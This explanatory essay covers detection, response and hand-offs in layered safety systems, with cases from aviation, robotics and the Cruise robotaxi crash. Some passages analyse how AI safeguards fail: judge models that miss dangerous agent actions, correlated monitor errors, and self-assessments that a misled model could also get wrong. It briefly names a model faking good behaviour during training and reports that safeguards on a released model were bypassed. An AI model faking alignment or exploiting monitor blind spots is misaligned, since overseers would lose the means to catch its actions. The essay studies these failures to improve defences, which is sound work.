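# Separating Detection from Response in Layered AI Safety Systems

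## What detection, response and the hand-off are

Many safety systems use one component to detect problems and another to select a response. A smoke sensor detects a fire but does not put it out. Similarly, a filter that screens messages to a chatbot can flag one without determining whether the company should refuse the user, answer more cautiously or call somebody. Industrial plants and aircraft have had this division for decades, and robots, driverless cars and public AI services now have it too. Even when both components work, people can get hurt because of what happens, or fails to happen, between detection and response.

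### The parts and their names

A fire in an office building can illustrate most of the vocabulary. The *detector* is the component that judges whether something is wrong, such as the smoke sensor on the ceiling. Roboticists mostly call it a "monitor", and AI companies often call it a "classifier". The *alarm* is the message the detector sends when it judges that something is wrong, such as the sensor's signal to the fire station. The *responder* is the component, person or organisation that chooses and carries out an action after an alarm, in this case the fire brigade. The *hand-off* is the passage from detector to responder, including the message, its timing and what each side assumes about the other. For example, the brigade might assume that somebody has unlocked the gate.

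Every detector has a *threshold*, the score above which it raises an alarm. For the smoke sensor, this is a density of smoke. An alarm set off by burnt toast is a *false alarm*, and failing to detect a cable smouldering inside a wall is a *miss*.

After an alarm, control often passes to a *fallback*: a simpler controller, a weaker model or a default action. In many buildings, a fire signal makes the lifts ignore their buttons, travel to the ground floor and stay there with their doors open. This is their *safe state*, a condition in which a system can stay without causing harm. Robots can be harder to stop safely. *Physical AI*, a survey of robotics by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), points out that a legged robot that freezes mid-stride may fall over. Cutting the power to a robot arm may make it drop whatever it is holding. The survey also distinguishes three outcomes that people often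 confuse: removing the immediate hazard, restoring the conditions for finishing the task, and resuming the task. A robot can achieve the first without being able to achieve the other two.

*Defence in depth* means stacking several imperfect layers, so that a danger that gets through one may be stopped by another. The office building has sensors, sprinklers and fire doors, and any of them can fail.

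### Three systems that split the work

The split between detection and response is especially explicit in a delivery robot that Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) tested in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*. The robot must stay within one metre of its planned path along a sidewalk. It uses a Simplex architecture, a design that *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical engineering, credits to Lui Sha's work of 2001. A capable but unverified controller normally steers; in one experiment it had learned to drive by imitating demonstrations. A simpler controller serves as a backup, and the researchers computed a certified set of positions and headings from which it can bring the robot back to the path. In every control cycle, a decision module predicts where the next command would take the robot and checks whether the backup could still recover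 from there. If not, the module switches control to the backup. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, divide that module into a boundary monitor that checks for danger and decision logic that selects which controller's command reaches the motors. The boundary monitor is the detector, while the decision logic and the backup controller make up the responder. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that a backup controller needs only a simple, verified way to keep or restore safety, and need not match what the advanced controller can do.

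In an AI service, software fills the same roles. A classifier reads each request and scores how likely it is to seek dangerous help. When the score crosses the threshold, the service sends the request to a weaker model, which answers in place of the stronger one. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, runs a fallback of this sort. The classifier is the detector, and the routing rule and weaker model together form the responder. The safety of this arrangement depends on the assumption that the weaker model cannot give the dangerous help even if it does not refuse.

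A robotaxi's responder may be a person in an office many miles away. When the car's software judges that it cannot resolve a scene, such as a police officer waving traffic onto the wrong side of the road, it sends a request for help along with camera images. The car needs a fallback while it waits, such as holding still or pulling over. Some robots use a statistical rule to decide when to ask for help. Gao and colleagues describe KnowNo, in which a language model scores the candidate actions. A statistical procedure, calibrated on earlier tasks, then keeps a set of them that should contain a correct one with a chosen probability. The robot acts if one candidate remains and asks a person if several do. The statistical guarantee covers only the set of candidates, not the person's answer or what the robot then does with it.

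### The chain that has to hold

An alarm prevents harm only if four things happen in order. The detector must recognise the danger, the alarm must reach a responder that is able and allowed to act, the responder must choose the right action, and it must complete that action before the harm occurs.

Robotics surveys from 2026 already divide the process along these lines. In *Towards Agentic Robots*, Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026) sort the literature into execution monitoring, response selection and recovery actions. Under response selection, they ask how a detected problem reaches the agent, since it can change the robot's behaviour only if the agent that chooses the next action can see it. Gao and colleagues add intervention authority, which is who or what may modify, reject or replace an action. An alarm cannot stop anything unless some component has that authority. In *Self-Improving Embodied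 Agents*, Dong, Xia and colleagues (2026) list three failures that can occur independently while a robot is running: the monitored condition may not cover the problem, the system may detect the violation late, or no recovery may remain by the time it does.

The chain has a simple formula:

P(harm averted) = P(detect) × P(deliver | detect) × P(choose | detect, deliver) × P(act in time | detect, deliver, choose)

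The vertical bar means "given that", so each factor is the chance that one link holds, given that all the earlier links held. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a detector catches 95% of dangerous events, that 98% of those alarms reach the responder, that the responder then picks the right action 90% of the time, and that 95% of the right actions finish in time. The product is

0.95 × 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.80

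One dangerous event in five gets through, though no link is below 0.90. Somebody who looked only at the detector's score would have expected one in twenty. The formula also shows where effort pays. A perfect detector would raise the total from 0.80 to 0.84, whereas raising the choice of action from 0.90 to 0.99 would bring it to about 0.88, and no test of the detector would register that improvement. (The formula counts only events in which the danger is real. A false alarm travels down the same chain, and the response to it can do harm of its own.)

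The "given that" matters in practice because alarms go off in atypical situations. Qin and colleagues report figures from a robot system called Agentic GR00T 2, in which a general-purpose AI agent watches a learned control policy and can take over when it sees signs of failure. On a set of simulated household tasks, the robot succeeded in 1,492 of the 1,512 episodes that the agent left alone and in 553 of the 988 in which it stepped in. The success rate was 82% across all 2,500 episodes, but 56% in those with an intervention. As the survey notes, the agent stepped in where things already looked bad, so the figures don't show how many of those episodes would have succeeded without help. Still, using 82% in the formula as the chance that a response works would be far too optimistic.

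A layer stops a dangerous event only if every link in it works, so the chances of success multiply and the total shrinks with each added link. Defence in depth uses several layers, and an event gets through only if all of them fail, so the chances of failure multiply. If two layers each stop 80% of dangerous events and fail independently, together they let through 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%.

That condition often doesn't hold. If both layers in the example share one detector, which misses 5% of the time, the share that gets through rises to about 7.5%, and no number of extra responders can bring it below 5%. Engineers use the term *common cause* for a fault or mistaken assumption that disables several layers at once. According to *GURU*, the main common-cause concern in nuclear plants is a software fault present in every identical copy of a control system, and the established defence is to use different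 designs. For robots, Gao and colleagues mention an out-of-date position estimate, which can cause errors in both the planner and the filter that checks the plan, and a shared power supply or processor, whose failure takes down both the robot's controller and its safeguards.

LEASH, a recent safeguard for robots, shows how well layered checks can work and how they could fail together. It checks the task as a whole, then each action, then selected operations just before they run, such as opening the gripper. Qin and colleagues report that over 276 simulated runs with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as the planner, adding LEASH cut the rate of harm from 11.23% to zero, and the share of tasks finished safely rose slightly. But according to Dong and colleagues, all three checks work from the current camera image and from the same safety policy as the planner. A blinded camera, or a hazard the policy leaves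 out, could therefore defeat all three at once.

### Hand-off failures, misses and broken parts

In a *hand-off failure*, each part meets its specification and the harm still happens. The alarm may leave out something the responder needs, come too late, reach no one responsible for acting, or help an attacker who wants to trigger the response.

A better hand-off can't fix a missed detection, because there is nothing to hand over. Agentic GR00T 2 reports 300 real-world attempts by a robot to build toy planes, tractors and cars, eight of which failed. In three of those eight, a screw was only partly driven in, but both the control policy and the supervising agent treated the step as complete. A detector specified to catch 95% of failures can miss one and still meet its specification, so the definition of a hand-off failure must also require that the detector raised an alarm.

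A broken actuator is a failure at the other end of the chain. If the alarm arrives and the controller orders the brakes on, but the brakes do not grip, then a part has failed to meet its specification, and the remedy is to repair or replace it.

Hand-off failures can be hard to see because the separate parts pass their tests. The closest thing to a controlled demonstration is an experiment on UniIntervene, a system that monitors whether a robot is still making progress and, when it intervenes, retrieves a goal for the robot to recover towards. Qin and colleagues removed the retrieved goal on two tasks and left the detector unchanged. The detector's F1 score, which falls with both misses and false alarms, stayed at 0.882, but task success dropped from 95% to 85%. The experiment covers only two tasks, but since detection was no worse, it shows that the robot did worse because the alarm came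 with less information.

Sometimes the trouble lies in an assumption that no single part owns. In a realistic simulation with wheel slip, the delivery robot of Jäger and colleagues crossed its one-metre margin when the decision module looked only a quarter of a second ahead or less, although the researchers had certified the fallback controller; they had done so on a simplified model of how the robot moves. Hobbs and colleagues describe another case, for aircraft with separate automatic functions for avoiding the ground and for staying out of forbidden airspace. If both alarms come at once, a decision module that deals with the most critical danger first will pull the aircraft clear of the ground and may fly it straight into the forbidden zone. Both detectors were right, and both recovery manoeuvres would have worked alone. (Given the alternative, a pilot might well accept the result.)

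The definition gets harder to apply when the responder is a person. In May 2016 a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues recount that a recorded voice in the cockpit called out "altitude, altitude" and then "pull up", and that the instructor, in another aircraft, radioed the student three times to recover. The student was unconscious and heard none of these warnings. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, installed on the jets less than two years earlier, saved the pilot by rolling the wings level and pulling up on its own, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

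The cockpit warning would have been a hand-off failure if the automatic system had not turned it into a near miss. Taking the warning by itself, one could reasonably call this a broken part instead, since the detector noticed the dive and the message reached the cockpit, but the responder was out of action. The choice of label depends on whether the designers should have expected to find the responder in that state when that particular alarm went off. Here they should have, because hard turns are exactly where fighter pilots black out, and a pilot who has blacked out is among those most likely to be diving at the ground. The same event created the danger and disabled the person who was supposed to deal with it, so a warning that depends on a conscious pilot fails in some of the very cases it is for. If the student had instead fainted from an undiagnosed heart condition just as an unrelated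 engine alarm sounded, "broken part" would be the better label.

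## Why designers keep detection and response apart

Separating detection from response makes hand-off failures possible, since a single component that did both would have no message to lose. Engineers usually give four reasons for separating them anyway. First, they can verify a small checker even when they cannot verify the complex system it guards. Second, different parties should hold the authority to accuse and the authority to punish. Third, teams can improve each part separately. Fourth, a separate safeguard fails independently of the system it guards, so the two should rarely fail together. Safety calculations depend most on this fourth reason, but it has the weakest support.

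### A checker small enough to verify

Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station has two systems, either of which can shut down its reactor alone. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software. According to Littlewood and Rushby's *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (2011), nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much code was free of faults, so the requirement was only that the system fail no more than once in a thousand demands. The secondary system is hard-wired, does much less and doesn't depend on software, so a claim that it had no design faults might have been credible.

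The Simplex architecture rests on the same reasoning. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a safeguard which only enforces safety limits can ignore the main controller's performance goals, so verifying it gets no harder as the controller grows more complex. This is attractive for AI systems, where good benchmark scores can hide unreliable behaviour. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 15 models and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Reliability here includes behaving the same way on repeated runs and recognising when failure is likely.

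However, verification compares a checker with a written property, and that property may be wrong. On 12 May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays went blank. Littlewood and Rushby trace the blackout to a monitor that checked for failures in the aircraft's data buses, the channels that carry readings between its computers. The monitor treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as physically implausible, and therefore as a sign of a faulty bus. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor raised an alarm, which triggered an automatic reset that blanked the screens. The monitor met its specification, so proving it correct would not have prevented the blackout.

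A proof also depends on a model of the physical system. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantee no longer holds if the real system differs significantly from the model, and that even with a safeguard, designers still need some confidence in the main controller. The case for verification still holds, but part of the difficulty moves from checking the code to deciding what the code should check.

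### Different hands for accusing and punishing

Courts separate prosecutors from judges so that the person who suspects somebody does not also pass sentence. A similar worry in safety systems is that a detector measures how suspicious something looks but not how much harm a response would do at that moment. On Flight 903, the alarm automatically triggered a reset, and no component accounted for how badly the pilots needed their instruments.

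A second pair of hands can also throw out a good case. In February 2005 an Airbus A340 on its way from Hong Kong to London lost two engines over Europe because the tanks feeding them had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers shared the job of pumping fuel between tanks. Both had known faults, and the one that the system rated healthier could not send its commands to the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel levels and generated a warning when they fell too low, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored that device unless both pumping computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest a plausible motive: the pumping computers had more sensor data, so deferring to them would avoid false alarms. (The crew landed safely at Amsterdam.)

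Sometimes no one is available to decide how to respond to a detection. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested safeguards that inspect what an AI agent is about to do, such as deleting a database, and then allow it, warn, block it or refer it to a human reviewer. Some of these safeguards are language models, known as judges. One judge referred 47 of the 560 actions it should have blocked. It misses 1.4% of the dangerous actions if a reviewer catches every referral, and 9.8% if there is no reviewer.

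Deciding separately how to respond takes time. The system that rescued an unconscious F-16 pilot detected the dive and pulled the aircraft up by itself, because there was no time for a separate decision. Dividing authority makes most sense where the action has serious consequences and there is time to weigh it. Even then, a designer may do better to choose the warning and the action together and have different components carry them out.

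### Improving one part at a time

A safeguard that works for any main controller lets engineers replace the controller without verifying the safeguard again. Hobbs and colleagues consider this a practical advantage of the approach, because developers want to update complex software quickly and verification is expensive.

But improving one part doesn't always improve the whole system. Yang added rules about cloud services to a filter that matches patterns in the text of an action. The new rules cut the filter's own misses by a fifth, but they stopped no additional dangerous actions when the filter worked alongside any three AI judges, because each trio already caught everything that the rules newly caught. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of the dangerous actions by itself, yet it caught a few that trios of judges had let through. A team that tuned each part by its own score would have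 kept the cloud rules and discarded the list.

Components can also change without anyone deciding to change them. Yang sent 112 batches to one judge, and in 50 of them the responses came from a different version of the model than the one requested. In 36 of those 50, the only sign of the change was a field recorded with each call. Written contracts between components help with this only if someone checks that each component is still the one specified in the contract.

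### The arithmetic of independence

Suppose a main system and its safeguard each fail in 5% of hard cases. If the failures are independent, both fail in 0.25% of those cases (0.05 × 0.05).

Now suppose that a fifth of each one's failures come from a common cause, which takes out both. The common cause strikes in 1% of hard cases, and each part fails for its own reasons in another 4%. Then

P(both fail) ≈ 0.01 + 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0116

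or about 1.2%, nearly five times the independent figure. Reliability engineers call that fifth the *beta factor*: the probability, when one part fails, that a common cause takes the other with it.

Most of the 1.2% comes from the shared 1%, so engineers gain more by halving the common cause than by halving each part's own failures. Halving each part's own failures, from 4% to 2%, lowers the joint rate only from 1.16% to 1.04%, while halving the common cause lowers it to 0.66%.

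Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the same relationship in terms of correlation. If the two parts fail with probabilities p₁ and p₂, then

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between the failures, which is zero if they are independent. In the worked example ρ is about 0.19. Most people would call that a weak correlation, and yet it multiplies the joint failures nearly fivefold.

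A main system and its safeguard can have a common cause of failure even if they share no code or sensors and their builders have never met. Littlewood and Rushby explain that some situations are harder than others for any design. If one case in ten is very difficult, and each system fails in half of the difficult cases and none of the rest, then each fails 5% of the time. Even if their failures are independent within the difficult cases, both fail in a quarter of them, which is 2.5% of all cases and ten times what full independence predicts. The main system fails only in difficult cases, where the safeguard is also more likely to fail. Careful experiments with separately written programs have found that designers cannot assume independent failures. Using different designs still helps, often considerably, but designers can't calculate how much by multiplying the two failure rates.

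### Shared computers and sensors

In the original Simplex architecture, the decision module and the backup controller can fail from a common cause. Both may be verified programs, but they often run on the same computer as the unverified controller. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues, 2017) points out that an operating-system crash can take down the decision module and the backup controller together, leaving the machine unprotected. *The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety* (Bak, Chivukula and colleagues, 2009) had already raised the same concern about the operating system and the processor, and proposed designing the hardware and software together to address it.

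Abdi and colleagues propose restarting the whole computer quickly enough to keep the physical machine safe. In each control cycle, the backup controller runs first and puts a safe command in the output buffer. The complex controller runs next, and the decision module runs last, replacing the safe command only if the complex controller's command passes its check. A crash partway through therefore leaves the safe command in place.

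A hardware timer called a watchdog handles crashes of the backup controller itself. Each critical program records when it finishes, and a monitoring program resets the timer only if those records are up to date. If a critical program has stalled, or the monitoring program has crashed, the timer runs out and restarts the computer. All the software reloads from read-only memory, and the unfinished tasks run again.

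The tasks must still meet their deadlines, which takes careful scheduling. In one of the paper's examples, three tasks fit comfortably on a processor until a restart interrupts them. The restart is assumed to take no time, but the repeated work makes one task miss its deadline. The method also assumes that a fault makes the critical programs stop producing output rather than produce wrong output, that sensor readings stay correct, and that faults do not come too close together. The method therefore removes one common cause and leaves others, including a fault that returns immediately after every restart.

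Sensors are harder to duplicate than programs, and two different programs give little protection if both start from the same bad data. In October 2008, an Airbus A330 had an accident near Learmonth, Australia, because of a poor algorithm for removing spikes from data on the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Airbus uses diverse software in its flight controls, but Littlewood and Rushby note that this algorithm had no diverse backup.

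### Letting the layers talk: Synergistic Simplex

Strict separation has its own drawback, because a safeguard that can't use the main system's results tends to intervene unnecessarily. An earlier design for driverless cars, called Perception Simplex, pairs a learned driving system with a verified obstacle detector that uses laser measurements. Engineers can prove that the detector will find any obstacle tall enough for its distance. If the learned system misses an obstacle, the safety layer stops the car. But the safety layer has no information about lanes, so it may also brake for a harmless object in the next lane.

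*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) lets information pass both ways between the learned system and the safety layer. When the learned system proposes an unsafe action, the safety layer first sends back the constraint that the action would break and requests another plan. It brakes only if the new plan is also unsafe. The learned system also sends the lane positions to the safety layer, so the car brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, eases off the throttle for one in a neighbouring lane and ignores those further away.

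Safety standards normally forbid a verified layer from relying on unverified learned outputs. Bansal and colleagues allow it only if the learned function is independent of the one the layer guards. A safety layer that guards obstacle detection may use lane detection, because neither function feeds the other. It may not use anything upstream of obstacle detection, such as a preprocessing step, because a fault there could cause both the learned detector and the safety layer to miss an obstacle. Bansal and colleagues prove that relying on such a step would break the original guarantee.

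In simulations with an undetected obstacle in a neighbouring lane, the car finished its route in 1 of 10 runs under the old design and 7 of 10 with lane information, and it never collided. In a separate simulator, sending constraints back to the planner let the car finish 29 of 39 runs with an obstacle in its own lane.

The new link also carries faults. Suppose lane detection and obstacle detection both fail. Let f₁ be the chance that the lane fault reaches the car's planner, f₂ the chance that the obstacle fault reaches it when the safety layer doesn't stop it, and f₃ the chance that the lane fault spreads to the safety layer. The probability that the planner goes wrong is f₁ under the old design and f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ under the new one. With invented values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5, that probability doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, though it would be 0.6 in a car with no safety layer.

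Bansal and colleagues reply that a car that cannot find its lane is in danger anyway, and that neither design guaranteed safety in that situation. This is a fair reply about the formal guarantee, but lane and obstacle detection are "independent" only in the sense that neither feeds the other. They use the same sensors, and in the test car they came from the same neural network, so glare or a fault in the network's early stages could disrupt both. The guarantee assumes working sensors and stationary obstacles, and the tests also assumed correct lane detection. The trade-off is sensible if double failures are rare, but the experiments do not measure how often they occur.

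### Safeguards that learned the same things

With AI safeguards, the shared component may be what the models learned. Yang's measurements come close to a direct test of this. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. If their errors were independent, both would have missed the same action 1.1% of the time, but this happened 5.2% of the time. A pattern-matching filter, which works in a completely different way and reads no model output, missed 13.4% by itself. The filter and one of those judges both missed only 1.3%, almost exactly the rate expected if their errors were independent.

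That result does not justify adopting a pattern filter. The filter missed 53% of actions involving cloud services, which its standard rules did not cover. Nobody was trying to evade it, and an attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them. Yang's stricter statistical tests also failed to establish independence, even though no correlation was visible.

Combining models from different companies may do little to reduce the errors they share. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models judge the same factual claims, reading each verdict from the model's internal activity. With one reading method, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly. The models' individual error rates had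 too large an effect for a modest drop in correlation to help much. Models' mistakes also grow more alike as their capabilities rise, according to *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that more accurate models make more similar errors.

Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask whether the methods for making AI systems behave as intended have the same problem. If ten techniques each failed 10% of the time and their failures were independent, all ten would fail at once in one of every ten billion cases. If their failures coincided perfectly, all ten would fail at once 10% of the time, which is worse than using one technique that fails 1% of the time.

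They then rate seven techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them. Three of the techniques are cheap to add to current models: training on people's ratings of answers (RLHF), training on an AI's ratings (RLAIF), and training a strong model on a weaker one's labels. All three may fail if

- capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly;
- a model starts faking good behaviour early in training;
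- narrow training on something like insecure code spreads into general misbehaviour;
- judging an answer is about as hard as producing it;
- good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations.

By these ratings, adding the other two to RLHF gives no protection beyond what RLHF already provides. A better pair would be debate, where two AIs argue in front of a human judge, and representation engineering, which adjusts the internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty. According to the ratings, the only weakness this pair clearly shares is the last one on the list. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often choose a technique that fails differently from the others over one that fails less frequently, if the techniques can work together.

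The ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, and they are not entirely consistent. In the table, the researchers rate one technique, in which people split tasks into pieces for weaker AIs, as prone to neither deception nor collusion, but in the text they write that it may be prone to both. Techniques that share a failure condition each have some chance of failing under it, but they don't necessarily fail on the same occasions. The analysis is best read as a list of suspected common causes to test.

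### When the probabilities do multiply

There is one case where multiplication is legitimate, and it depends on the checker being simple. Littlewood and Rushby stop asking how often the checker fails and ask how likely it is to contain any dangerous flaw at all. If the main system fails on a given demand with probability p_A, and the checker is flawed with probability p_B, the chance that both let a demand through is at most p_A × p_B. A flaw is a fixed fact about the checker. The difficulty of today's case, which may well have tripped the main system, has no bearing on whether the flaw is there. (They assume, pessimistically, that a flawed checker fails whenever the main system does.)

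The bound still needs a term, C, for failures caused by shared sensors and misunderstood requirements, which makes it roughly C + p_A × p_B. Littlewood and Rushby suggest one in 100,000 as a cautious value for C. If the main system fails once in a thousand demands (p_A) and the checker has a 1% chance of being flawed (p_B), the total is two in 100,000. Cutting the chance of a flaw tenfold, to 0.1%, lowers the total to 1.1 in 100,000, and almost all the remaining risk then comes from what the two parts share.

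Designers can credibly claim that a small verified checker is flawless, but not that an AI judge is, because the judge is a large neural network. Keeping the checker separate lets it stay small, which makes it easier to verify, but separation alone does not make the components independent.

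## What an alarm tells the responder

A checker small enough to verify usually has a small output too. It may take in camera images, laser measurements and several seconds of history, but output only one word or number. This is often enough. For example, if the only response to a smoke alarm is to leave the building, the people inside need to know only that it is ringing. The output is inadequate when the responder has several possible actions and the alarm omits the information needed to choose between them.

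### What a label leaves out

A bare alarm signal leaves out the location, cause and severity of the problem, and the uncertainty of the detection. A fire brigade that gets only this signal from an office tower doesn't know which floor to go to, or whether the fire is electrical, in which case water could make things worse. It also can't tell a smouldering wastepaper basket from a burning storey, or a reading just over the threshold from an unmistakable one. If no signal comes, the brigade can't tell a floor without smoke from a floor whose sensor has lost power.

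Flight 903, the Airbus whose displays went blank, was harmed because its monitor's alarm did not preserve the cause. The alarm did not allow for the possibility that the aircraft really was rolling as fast as measured, which was the one case in which a reset was dangerous.

An alarm should include a detail only if it would change what the responder does. To find these details, a designer can list the available actions and ask, for each pair, which fact would make one better than the other.

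*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method built by Anthropic that gives reviewers more than a suspicion score. Just after replying, Claude assesses each conversation and records whether the user may be seeking something harmful, the kind of harm, how high a priority human reviewers should give it, whether Claude refused, and a one-sentence reason for the judgement. A request that Claude refused is less urgent than one it answered, for example, and a suspicion score alone would not separate the two. The added detail takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation and has to write only a few more words.

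On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. These figures measure how well the method agrees with another classifier on whether to raise an alarm, not whether its stated reasons are correct. The same model holds the conversation and assesses it, so a user who misled Claude about the purpose of a request may have misled the assessment as well.

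### "Nothing found" and "could not see"

A detector with only two outputs gives the same "no" when it has looked and found nothing as when it could not look. The difference can be large. Suppose a car has just hit a pedestrian, and that, before anyone checks the sensors, there is a probability p that the person is now underneath it. Let m be the probability that the detector misses somebody who is there. Leaving false alarms aside,

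P(person under car | nothing detected) = pm / (pm + 1 − p)

If p is one half and a detector with a clear view misses 5% of people, "nothing detected" lowers the probability that someone is there to about 5%. If the car's own bodywork blocks the view, m is 1 and the probability stays at 50%. The output is the same in both cases, but a responder that treats it as "nobody there" is right about 95% of the time when the view is clear and half the time when it is blocked.

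The remedy is to add a third output, "unknown", and a rule for responding to it. KnowNo does this for choices of action by having a robot ask for help when several actions remain plausible. The same idea applies to objects that a detector has been tracking. When a tracked pedestrian drops out of the data, the pedestrian is almost certainly still nearby, so the detector should report "position unknown". If the software deletes the track instead, it treats the pedestrian as absent.

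### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

A robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, made both mistakes in San Francisco in 2023, with terrible results. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from two investigation reports that Cruise commissioned, one by a law firm and one on the technical causes.

At about 9:29 p.m., the driverless Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan pulled away side by side from a traffic light. A woman was crossing the far side of the intersection against the signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and then stopped in the Nissan's, blocked by oncoming traffic. During the 2.6 seconds she spent in its lane, the Cruise car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles per hour, because its software predicted that she would be out of the lane by the time it got there. The software also predicted paths for her and the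 Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for the possibility of one. The Nissan struck her at 21.7 miles per hour, and its driver fled.

The impact threw her into the path of the Cruise car, whose software had been tracking her for more than half a minute. The software lost its steady track of her two seconds before the car hit her. The car braked because something was occupying the road ahead, which the software classed as possibly a person. It would have avoided her if it had braked the moment she entered the lane. It hit her at 18.6 miles per hour, and its left front wheel ran over her.

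According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed with the US road-safety regulator, the software could respond to a collision by making the car pull over out of traffic or stay where it was, depending on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The software labelled this collision a side impact, which triggered a pullover. The car came to rest 1.78 seconds after hitting the woman and started moving again 0.05 seconds later. It dragged her roughly 20 feet, at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

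The car stopped only because its wheels were slipping against her legs, which the software registered as a problem with the car's motion. Otherwise, it might have gone on for up to 100 feet.

Better information was available inside the car. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them, but it neither classified nor tracked them. The diagnosis of the impact relied on tracking data from just before the collision, when she was so close that the car's own body largely hid her from its laser sensors. So the label rested on a poor view, and nothing in "side impact" conveyed that. The presumption that the object might be a person, which had been reason enough to brake, did not keep the car from driving off two seconds later. (A mapping error also helped to set it moving. Koopman replies that map errors are inevitable and that the system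 has to cope with them.)

This was partly a detection error, since the label was false, but the software did detect a collision, and the technical investigators identified no hardware or software failure. The mistake did so much damage because the response treated a guess as a fact. An alarm that read "collision, type uncertain, pedestrian last seen a few feet away, no view underneath" would have given the car little reason to move. Koopman proposes that the car should not move until the position of every pedestrian, including anyone who may be under it, is unambiguous. He would also have the car wait briefly for remote staff. A waiting car blocks traffic, and the city had criticised Cruise heavily for stranded cars, which may explain why the designers favoured a quick pullover. The safety of standing still also depends on where the car is.

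At Cruise, a single component, the Collision Detection Subsystem, handled both detection and response, so separating the two jobs did not cause the crash. Even with the jobs combined, the subsystem lost information because it reduced the collision to a few characteristics before choosing an action. The remedy was to update that subsystem, and according to Cruise, a car with the new software would have remained stationary.

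Cruise also estimated that the flaw could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. The recall covered 950 copies of the software. If each had driven 50,000 miles a year (an invented figure), such a collision would have happened between once every two years and nearly five times a year. Cruise spent about three weeks on the estimate, using past driving data and simulations of comparable situations. The estimate therefore depends on Cruise's judgment of which situations were comparable, and some of its staff had called the idea of tracking the pedestrian through such a collision an "insane hypothetical".

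### What the remote staff knew

Information was lost a second time that night, as it passed between people. Cruise's remote assistance staff, contractors in Arizona, were connected to the car's video and audio within five seconds of the impact, while the car was still dragging the woman. They saw her thrown onto the hood, and according to one account in the investigation, they could "see and hear the bumps". They connected too late to stop the pullover, but they knew almost at once what kind of accident it was.

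Very little of this reached the people in San Francisco who had to manage the company's response. Koopman sets out the sequence:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9:31 pm | A bystander's call alerts the emergency services. Nothing indicates that Cruise or its contractors ever called them. |
| 9:32 pm | The car sends remote staff a 14-second video that shows the collision but not the dragging. |
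| 9:49 pm | Cruise's incident team rates the crash "Sev-1", a minor collision, on the basis of the remote staff's description. |
| 10:17 pm | Contractors at the scene note that the car moved after the crash, and find blood and skin on the road. |
| 11:31 pm | Cruise raises the rating to "Sev-0", a major accident with injury. |
| 3:45 am | A message to the crisis team states unambiguously that the car drove forward with the woman underneath. |

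The crisis team worked out the last point from data held by the remote assistance centre, more than six hours after staff there had watched it happen. The two groups apparently didn't discuss it for weeks. Like "side impact", "minor collision" was a short, incorrect label, and it did the same damage because the people who received it based their plans on it. Koopman recommends a script for such hand-offs that specifies what information must be passed on, highlights injuries and requires a log kept at the time.

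By the time Cruise was briefing officials and journalists the next day, more than 100 of its people knew about the dragging. City officials saw the full video and discussed the dragging with the company. But journalists saw a clip that ended at the moment of impact, Cruise left the dragging out of its first written report to the federal regulator, and the state regulator said it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise had the information by then but did not volunteer it. California suspended the company's permits on 24 October, the chief executive resigned, and Cruise cut 24% of its workforce.

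The account has limits. Parts of the technical report are blacked out, the investigators interviewed only available employees and contractors, and some participants recalled colleagues discussing the dragging before 4 am. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports show Cruise in the best possible light. The reports are still damning, so his caveat hardly weakens the main findings.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

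In June 2026, an alarm that contained too little information led to the shutdown of a commercial AI model for almost three weeks. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners. Two days after the release, Amazon told the US government that its researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

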